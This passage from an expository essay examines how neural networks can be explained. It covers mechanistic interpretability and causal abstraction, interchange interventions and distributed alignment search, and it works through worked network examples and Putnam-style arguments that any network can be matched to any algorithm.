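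This seems to rule out interventions, because Woodward defines them in causal terms. Buijsman takes Woodward's conditions, removes the word "cause" and finds that changes to a network still meet them. Besides overriding whatever normally fixes X, an intervention on X must affect the output only through X and be independent of anything that affects the output by another route. A small network can compute |x| as follows:

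- h₁ = x if x is positive, otherwise 0
- h₂ = −x if x is negative, otherwise 0
- y = h₁ + h₂

For x = −3, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 3 and y is 3. If we set h₁ to 5 regardless of x and leave h₂ alone, y becomes 8, and it changes only because h₁ did. This is true whether or not h₁ is a physical thing.

Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so it is hard to say what would follow if, for example, 2 + 2 were 5. Buijsman borrows a theory that handles such cases by comparing impossible worlds. We rarely need it for networks, because the changes we ask about are possible calculations. To find what the network would have given for −4, we evaluate the same function at another point, and to see the effect of setting h₁ to 5, we evaluate a slightly different function.

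A harder problem is the direction of explanation. Causes explain their effects and not the other way round, and nobody would explain what is in a mammogram by citing the label that a network gave it. But an equation can be read in either direction. Some philosophers answer that the input fixes the output but not vice versa. An output of 3 from our network, for instance, could come from 3 or −3. Buijsman, drawing on the philosopher Marc Lange, does not think this is enough. If we look for the nearest input, we can say that had the output been 5 instead of 3, the input would have been −5 instead of −3. Tools that generate counterfactual explanations make this sort of calculation. If a network doubles its input, we don't even need a measure of distance, because each output comes from only one input.

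Buijsman's solution is to appeal to the order in which software executes. The program uses h₁ to compute y, so overwriting y at the end does not change h₁. Order in time is not enough, because a computer might calculate h₁ before h₂ even though neither depends on the other. The relevant order comes from which values each step uses, and the program specifies these without reference to any particular machine. Buijsman also suggests that we could rely on the order of causes in the computers that run the program. This seems unnecessary, and it would make the account less independent of causation than it first appears.

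### Networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook take nearly the opposite approach and recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers should break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation) and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Kästner and Crook argue that tools for explaining single outputs cannot replace this work. The image model CLIP, for instance, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers could explain it once they had found units inside the model that respond to both images and text.

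Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers grouped the units in its first five convolutional layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. They found that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and then into curves. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters. To check that the units were not just detecting a few familiar curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different fills and colours. One researcher then followed the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to test images much as the original did.

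The hand-built network is good evidence that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour. It does not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because a different one might produce similar responses, so tracing the connections matters too. The result also covers only the early layers of one network, whereas Kästner and Crook hope to explain how whole systems work.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) considers the objection that networks are too abstract to be mechanisms. Rabiza concedes that a description of a network omits physical details that a full mechanistic explanation would include, and calls such descriptions "mechanism sketches". These sketches still give some information about the hardware, since any device that runs the network must be able to distinguish its values and combine them as specified. Rabiza also cites the Turing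 machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. We can explain its computations by what these parts do, even if nobody builds one.

This defends the mechanists' methods better than it defends the claim that networks are literally mechanisms. Olah and colleagues could have run the same experiments even if they had agreed with Buijsman that a network is a mathematical object. Buijsman suggests talking about a network's "operations" instead of its "activities", and thinks a mechanistic account would then differ little from an account of what depends on what.

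### Does a network contain its own explanation?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field that Olah's work belongs to, by four requirements on its explanations.

| Requirement | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | the explanation is about the network itself, such as the probabilities a language model gives for the next piece of text | explanations of the larger system, such as reading the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers |
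| Ontic | it refers to things that really exist | useful fictions and rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | it follows the process from input to output, step by step and without gaps | correlations, purposes (the heart is for pumping blood) and general laws |
| Falsifiable | some possible test result would count against it | accounts that would fit any result |

The third requirement excludes both of Hempel's accounts of explanation, the deductive-nomological and the inductive-statistical. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining a field, and they do not claim that other kinds of interpretability are useless.

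Taken literally, the second requirement would leave the field with nothing to explain, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities" but also describe neural networks as abstract and not physical. A more sensible reading is that the parts mentioned in an explanation must really be in the network, so that changing them has the predicted effects.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They reason that a network can do well on new data only if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and that it stores these as internal structure. They call the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation". An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer.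 Matching the outputs is not enough. For example, explaining our |x| network as squaring its input and then taking the positive square root gives the right output for every input, but for −3 the intermediate value is 9, where the network has 0 and 3.

This standard is useful, but a complete record of the activations meets it perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress the computation in a way that helps people understand it. They accept that the best explanation then depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and goals, so the network alone does not determine it. They also acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty shortcuts, and that there may be little worth extracting from these.

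Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that there is just one explanation to extract is also doubtful. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. The two views are compatible if the one true explanation is the network's entire computation and researchers summarise it in different ways. But then the summaries that people want are not unique.

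Páez's dilemma applies here too. If internal structure counts as an explanation, every network trivially contains one. Erasmus and colleagues reject a similar view for this reason, saying that people who ask for explainable AI are not asking for explanations of that sort. The more substantial claim is that people can turn the structure into a short, true account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think the field cannot succeed unless it is true. The curve detectors support the conjecture for one part of one network.

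### Questions that need no causes

The two sides mostly accept the same what-if tests. Mechanists overwrite activations and see what changes. Buijsman would let researchers keep using the mathematics of causal models on networks, as long as they read the arrows as dependence and not causation. Páez has reservations about counterfactual theories of explanation but considers them a more natural fit for networks than physical mechanisms. Both sides can agree that setting h₁ to 5 gives an output of 8. So for questions about why a network gives a particular output, it makes little practical difference whether we call the dependence causal. The distinction does matter for hardware faults and for advice about what a loan applicant should do, since both involve events in the world.

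Other questions do seem answerable without citing causes. Suppose a researcher trains a thousand networks to compute X xor U, the function from the coin example, but leaves out the non-linear rule that normally follows each layer's sums. All thousand fail because no weights will work. Layers that only multiply and add reduce to a single formula, aX + bU + c, however many of them there are. The output must be 0 when X and U are both 0, so c = 0. It must be 1 when only one of them is 1, so a = 1 and b = 1. But then the output is 2 when both are 1, and it should be 0.

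Buijsman, following Lange, calls this "explanation by constraint". Tracing the causes of each failure would give the researcher a thousand separate explanations, none of which would show that the next network must fail too. The algebra shows that it must, without using the weights or the training data.

One of Buijsman's own examples is a conflict between three definitions of fairness. A test for carriers of a disease might be expected to give women and men the same rate of positive results, the same rate of positive results among carriers (t), and the same rate of negative results among non-carriers. The last is equivalent to the same rate of false positives (f). If a share p of a group are carriers, the group's overall rate of positive results is

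tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Suppose 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are carriers (p), and a test is positive for 90 per cent of carriers (t) and 20 per cent of non-carriers (f). Then 41 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men test positive. When t and f are the same for both groups, the overall rates of positive tests can be equal only if p is also the same or if t = f, which would mean the test cannot distinguish carriers from non-carriers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2016 for tests that give risk estimates.

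This explanation still answers a what-if question, because all three definitions could hold if women and men were equally likely to be carriers. But it applies equally to a doctor with a paper form and a neural network, so it can't depend on how networks work. We need to know about the network and its training only if we ask which of the three definitions a particular network violates, and why that one.

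Buijsman's other example is less convincing. Large networks often do well on new cases, even though they have so many parameters that one would expect them to memorise their training data and do badly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that training has two phases, in which the network first stores a lot of information about its inputs and then discards what it does not need for prediction. Buijsman counts this as an explanation by constraint because any method of prediction has to trade compression against accuracy. But the claim that a network would have memorised more without the second phase is about what happened during training, and it looks like an ordinary causal claim. Räz found in 2024 that nobody had a satisfactory explanation of why large networks do so well on new data.

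A mathematical result can also explain less than it seems to. Räz discusses a theorem showing that networks of a certain type can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. The theorem explains how such a network could fit complicated data, but not how any actual network came to do so, because the training methods people use may never find the right weights.

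Räz concludes that machine learning has several kinds of explanation, which differ in what they explain and in what they use to explain it. One explanation might use the trained network to account for a single output, while another might also use the training procedure to account for the network's general behaviour. Räz still requires an explanation to fit the facts, not just satisfy the person asking. A patient who asks why the network called her mammogram "dense" needs to know how that label depended on her image. A regulator who asks why every supplier's test fails at least one of the three definitions of fairness needs the algebra, because inspecting the suppliers' networks would not provide the answer.

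## How can a short algorithm be shown to describe a network?

As the |x| network showed, an algorithm can match all of a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Causal abstraction also requires that changing an intermediate value in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm.

### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab introduce the idea with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds the third to the partial sum. Suppose a researcher suspects that the hidden activation L₃ holds the partial sum. On the input [1, 3, 5], the partial sum would be 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], the partial sum would be 9 and the output is 15.

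To test this, the researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] again but overwrites L₃ with the value it had on [4, 5, 6]. If L₃ holds the partial sum, the output should now be 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct total for either input. Other hypotheses about L₃ predict other outputs.

| What L₃ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| the first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
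| the sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 9 |

This is patching, known in the theory of causal abstraction as an interchange intervention. The base is the input the network is processing, here [1, 3, 5], and the source is the input that supplies the new value. The researcher makes the same change to the algorithm, setting its partial sum to 9 while it processes [1, 3, 5], and compares its result with the network's.

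One output of 14 could be a coincidence, and some swaps can't show whether L₃ holds the partial sum. With [2, 2, 6] as the source, the partial sum is 4 again, so the output should stay at 9 whether L₃ holds the partial sum or does nothing. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If 900 out of 1,000 swaps give the predicted total, the IIA is 0.9.

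Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a low IIA, either because it gets the right answers in some way other than the one proposed or because the researcher has looked for the partial sum in the wrong place.

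### Two routes to the same state

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, and H is the algorithm, written as a causal model. An intervention on the network is written i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" means computing the value of every variable. The function τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm.

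Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an earlier version of this condition, in which two procedures must give the same result. In the addition example, one procedure is to overwrite L₃, run the network and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention, by setting the algorithm's partial sum to 9, and then run the algorithm. Both should give 14. If the results match for every intervention that ω covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The condition compares every variable of the algorithm, whereas IIA compares only the outputs.

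The condition goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, who called the relation an exact transformation. They asked when two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail, as when physicists describe a gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. They also required that if one intervention on the detailed model includes another, the intervention ω assigns to the first must include the one it assigns to the second.

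A summary variable is legitimate only if the distinctions it drops make no difference to the rest of the model. Rubenstein and colleagues give total cholesterol as an example that fails this test. Some studies found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. According to the consensus they cite, one component, LDL, is harmful and the other, HDL, is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the heart. In the three-number network, two numbers can be replaced by their sum because 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 have the same effect on everything that follows.

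Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive, partly because the analyst chooses τ and ω separately, and a convenient choice of ω can hide important differences between the models. They propose a series of stricter definitions in which τ determines which interventions match.

One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a simpler model that records only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group also fixes its total, so the simpler model has a matching intervention. But if only one vote is fixed, the total can still take almost any value, and the simpler model has no matching intervention. An abstraction therefore can't be used to answer every question about the detailed system.

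### A network made of thirteen numbers

Beckers and Halpern expect the strictest definition in the series, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate group of low-level variables and a rule for computing the variable's value from that group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction can be built from three operations: ignoring some low-level variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of each group.

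Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to illustrate this. The network takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of squares and a pair of circles are alike, and so are a square with a circle and a star with a triangle. Psychologists have used this task, called hierarchical equality, to study abstract reasoning in children and animals.

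The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for the other two. The answer C is 1 ("alike") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

The network takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which are each 0 or 1 here. Let ReLU(n) be n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer is

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
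- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Write p for h₁ + h₂, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it does not, and q for h₃ + h₄, which does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output layer adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, so the output is

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "not alike".

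| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | alike |

The network is right in all four cases, but that shows only that its outputs match the algorithm's. To match the internal variables too, the alignment assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way from h₃ and h₄. Grouping these units and ignoring the second hidden layer reduces the thirteen variables to seven.

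Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 1). Both pairs match, so all four activations in the first hidden layer are 0 and the answer is "alike". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs, so h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the base run gives p = 1 and q = 0, and the output becomes 0.01, or "not alike". In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, so C becomes 0, which also means "not alike".

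With 16 inputs, there are 256 such swaps for B₁, 256 for B₂ and 4,096 that replace both at once from separate sources. Running them all is unnecessary, because the later layers use h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, and h₃ and h₄ only through theirs, so every swap reduces to one of the four rows in the table. The IIA is 100 per cent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked the condition by computer for a larger version of this network, with three shapes instead of two values.

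A poor alignment of the same network scores much lower. If a researcher assigns only h₁ to B₁, swaps fail whenever h₂ matters. For example, the values in the first pair of the source (0, 1, 0, 0) differ, but its h₁ is 0, so copying h₁ into (0, 0, 1, 1) changes nothing. This alignment gives the predicted output in 176 of the 256 swaps, an IIA of about 69 per cent. That is a weaker result than it may seem, because leaving the network unchanged would give the predicted output in 128, or 50 per cent.

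A perfect IIA does not guarantee that the network and the algorithm agree on activations that no input produces. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive, so no input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If someone sets them both to 1 while the second pair matches, p is 2 and the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "not alike". But because h₁ equals h₂, the alignment maps the first pair to "same", and the algorithm outputs "alike". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid such conflicts by leaving the alignment undefined for activations that no input produces. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for all variables indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. This is true only if "possible" excludes values like these.

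How finely to divide a variable's values also matters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. In the small network, B₁ likewise merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different", because the answer is the same whichever of the two neurons is active.

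### The same network in other coordinates

The hand-built network is unusually tidy, because each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. Training usually produces networks in which one neuron takes part in representing several things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can defeat a search for groups of neurons, using a network with two neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂":

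- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8

Only the input (1, 1) passes the threshold, with 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88. The obvious algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ separately and then combines them. Suppose h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. Swapping h₁'s value for the base input (0, 1) with its value for the source input (1, 1) should change the stored pair to (1, 1) and the answer to "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The reverse assignment, with x₂ in h₁ and x₁ in h₂, also fails on this swap.

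The coefficients 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The hidden layer has simply rotated the two inputs by that angle, and rotating it back recovers them:

- r₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
- r₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Now the researcher can rotate the activations, swap r₁, and rotate the result back. With the same base and source, (r₁, r₂) changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so h₁ and h₂ become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true" as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer. The algorithm described the network correctly all along, but no single neuron corresponded to either of its variables.

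Changing to r₁ and r₂ is an example of a translation, a redescription of the network in new variables. It is reversible because h₁ and h₂ can be recovered from r₁ and r₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. This means one may first change the variables and then group them.

This definition depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit for the same–different task. One part, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Their translation defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. In these variables, the circuit is exactly the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂.

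However, to set B₁ to 1 in this circuit, the researcher must fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this as an implementation, though not necessarily one that explains much. Many people would say that the circuit does not really use the algorithm and that the researcher has rebuilt it to fit. A proof shows that almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs if every translation is allowed, so most researchers allow only simple translations, such as rotations.

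Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express many of the existing definitions of abstraction in a common mathematical language, and note that there is no consensus on which is appropriate in which situation. They also propose a stronger version of constructive abstraction, in which the two models must agree about the overall effects of interventions and each rule in the high-level model must also match a specific part of the low-level one.

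### Learning the rotation

In the two-neuron network, someone who knows the weights can see which rotation to use. A layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many possible rotations to try by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds one by training.

Let h_base and h_source be the activations of one layer on the two inputs, and let R be a rotation. DAS replaces the base activations with

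h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source).

P₁ keeps only the rotated coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The method rotates both sets of activations, replaces the base's chosen coordinates with the source's, rotates back with R⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. An algorithm with two variables, such as B₁ and B₂, has two separate sets of coordinates, and each set can take its values from a different source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that a further set of coordinates holds activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

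DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation, R, and improves it. For each combination of base and source, the algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network assigns to that answer. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, adjusts R to reduce the total loss. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

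*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses this kind of loss to change the network, training it to match a chosen algorithm. The addition network, for example, would be trained to output 14 after the swap between [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6]. This method is useful for building a network, but it cannot show how an existing one works.

The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the search for the right number with a learned mask that gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. It applies this method to Alpaca, a language model. The outcome can also depend on DAS's starting rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result.

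### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then tested DAS on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. The network had three layers and represented each object as a list of random numbers. After training, it was right every time, including on objects it had not seen before. They wanted to know if it computed whether each pair matched and then compared the two results, as psychologists often suppose people do.

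They compared this algorithm with two others that also solve the task. One computes in advance only whether the first pair matches, and the other stores the first object and computes everything else in the final step. For each, they searched for the best rotation and for groups of neurons that might work equally well. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer.

| What the algorithm stores | Learned rotation | Best block of neighbouring neurons | Grouping closest to the rotation |
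|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The two possible answers are equally common in these tests, so always giving the same answer would score 0.50. The rotation achieved a perfect match for the algorithm that checks both pairs, and the groups of neurons scored much lower. The high score for checking only the first pair is consistent with this, because that algorithm is the full one with B₂ ignored. In the third layer, the best score for the full algorithm was only 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then.

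These results do not quite rule out that some grouping of neurons would work. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and the search tried only blocks of neighbouring ones. The grouping closest to the rotation scored 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best block, so the search missed at least one better grouping. But a grouping would have to score far higher than any of these to match the rotation.

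A second check tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" hold that fact or only the two objects, from which the network could work it out later. The original swaps cannot distinguish these possibilities, because copying both objects from the source would also copy whether they match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation to find the first object within those coordinates. It reached an IIA of only 0.51, which suggests that the network had computed the relation and discarded the objects, at least in that part of the layer.

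The same check had a different result for BERT, a language model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. If both sentences contain "not", the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the relation between the two words that differ, such as "taxi" and "car", and another for the presence of a negation. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer. But a second rotation found the identity of a word within the coordinates for the relation, with an IIA of 0.98, so the network was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them.

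The original match for BERT was correct in that swapping those coordinates has the effects the algorithm predicts, but BERT had not yet worked out the relation by the ninth layer. Even a perfect IIA is compatible with a more detailed algorithm in which the network has computed something different at that point.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether DAS could find a match in networks that had learned nothing, using networks with random weights that got the task right only half the time. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because so many random combinations were available. A high IIA is therefore more convincing in a small network than in a very large one. Later work has found misleading matches even when researchers allow only linear maps.

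### Partial matches

Perfect matches are unlikely in networks that do complicated tasks, so researchers need to measure how good an imperfect match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: a measure of how far apart two states of the algorithm are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the results into one number. IIA scores each swap 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, then averages the scores.

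A low average error can hide serious errors in individual cases. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues consider a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler one that handles only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation between them rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25 = 42, the detailed model's answer rounds to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Its average error is therefore 4.5, but its largest is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error, which is more useful to someone who needs a guarantee.

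The score also depends on which interventions the researcher tries. In the two-neuron network, the mistaken alignment of h₁ with x₁ fails on one of the 16 combinations of base and source, so its IIA is 94 per cent. But the algorithm predicts no change in the answer for 12 of the 16, so an intervention that did nothing would score 75 per cent. Of the four swaps that should change the answer, three do. An IIA is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what an irrelevant swap would score.

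A less accurate algorithm may be the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the same–different algorithm almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network exactly. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm and not the first.

But if the algorithm includes every exception, it no longer describes any of them as mistakes. With the simpler algorithm, a researcher can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it wrongly represented two objects as the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may also be more useful for prediction. IIA is always higher for the algorithm with the exception, so a researcher who prefers the simpler one has to justify that choice by the purpose of the explanation.

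## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

An older argument in philosophy resembles the proof that, if researchers allow every translation, almost any network matches any algorithm with the same outputs. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. A basic traffic light, for example, goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock also passes through a series of states, because its temperature and the positions of its molecules keep changing. If we label its state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green", and the next two "amber" and "red", the rock has gone through the traffic light's sequence. Other labels would make it match other automata. Putnam concluded that running the right program cannot be what gives something a mind, because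 rocks would run that program too. John Searle made a similar argument.

In *On implementing a computation*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1994) proposed that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) used this to answer Putnam. Labelling one sequence of states afterwards is not enough. If the traffic light has a pedestrian button, pressing it would have turned the light red sooner, but the labels do not specify what in the rock corresponds to the button or what pressing it would have done. Chalmers also prefers automata whose states have several parts. Each part needs its own counterpart in the physical system, which rules out many accidental matches.

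Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton actually passes through in one run. Whether this is a problem for Chalmers depends on whether reproducing one run of a program is enough to implement it. It clearly isn't enough for explaining networks, since people want to know what a network would do with other inputs.

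Causal abstraction is not enough to avoid Putnam's problem, even though it seems to meet Chalmers's requirements. A researcher who swaps a partial sum into a network tests what would have happened if that sum had been different, and tests each variable separately.

### Five conditions and a perfect match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts. The map must be reversible and work on one layer at a time, but it can be arbitrarily complicated.

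| Condition | Meaning | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | for text, and for images of a fixed size |
| No lost information | in every layer, different inputs give different activations | with probability 1 for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models; not always for other networks |
| Every output within reach | at every layer, some activations would make the network give any chosen output, without a tie | usually, though a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce some words |
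| Enough room | the layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, one neuron each, with a neuron to spare in every layer | if the network is large enough for the algorithm |
| Right answers | the network solves the task on every input | for networks that have learned the task perfectly |

Because of the last condition, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the task that the network solves, so a network that adds numbers cannot be matched to an algorithm that multiplies them.

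The addition network from earlier illustrates the proof. Suppose one of its layers has different activations for every input, and each input has a serial number, such as 17 for [1, 3, 5] and 42 for [4, 5, 6]. The map gives the layer new coordinates, each of which contains the input's serial number. With one coordinate for the partial sum and one spare, the activations for [1, 3, 5] become (17, 17) and those for [4, 5, 6] become (42, 42). Without an intervention, the map translates (17, 17) back into the original activations, and the network outputs 9 as usual.

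Copying the coordinate for the partial sum from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so the map's designer can decide which activations it stands for. The algorithm takes its partial sum, 4 + 5 = 9, from input 42 and its third number, 5, from input 17, so its output is 14. The designer therefore chooses activations that make the rest of the network output 14, which is possible because it can produce every output. Some of these activations are always unused, because a small enough change to the activations leaves the output the same.

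The same trick works for an algorithm that adds the *last* two numbers first. The partial sum from input 42 is then 5 + 6 = 11 and the first number from input 17 is 1, so the designer makes (42, 17) stand for activations that give 12. The network matches both algorithms perfectly with the same weights.

In both cases the designer worked out the algorithm's answers in advance and built them into the map. The rotation that worked for the two-neuron network in the previous section contained no answers, because it turned the activations by the same 20 degrees for every input.

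The condition about lost information is a serious restriction. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates it, because a first pair of (0, 0) and a first pair of (1, 1) both give h₁ = h₂ = 0. As a result, the network can't be matched to an algorithm that stores the first object and compares everything at the end. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0), copying the first object from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the answer to "not alike", while copying it from (0, 0, 0, 0) should change nothing. But these two sources have identical activations in every hidden layer, so no map can treat them differently. Even with unlimited maps, a failed match can show that a network has lost information an algorithm needs.

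The proof also relies on real numbers, which can store unlimited information because they have unlimited decimal places, while the numbers in a computer can store only a limited amount. Experiments are needed to test whether people can find such maps for actual networks.

### Matches for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigned a group of neurons to each variable, as in a constructive abstraction. The linear maps were rotations like those DAS learns. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the activations in complicated ways, but only through steps that can be undone.

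They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment of Geiger, Wu and colleagues on a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the match to the algorithm that checks both pairs got much worse in the third layer, as it had in the original experiment. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in all three layers. This removed the difference between layers that had looked like evidence about where in the network the computation happens.

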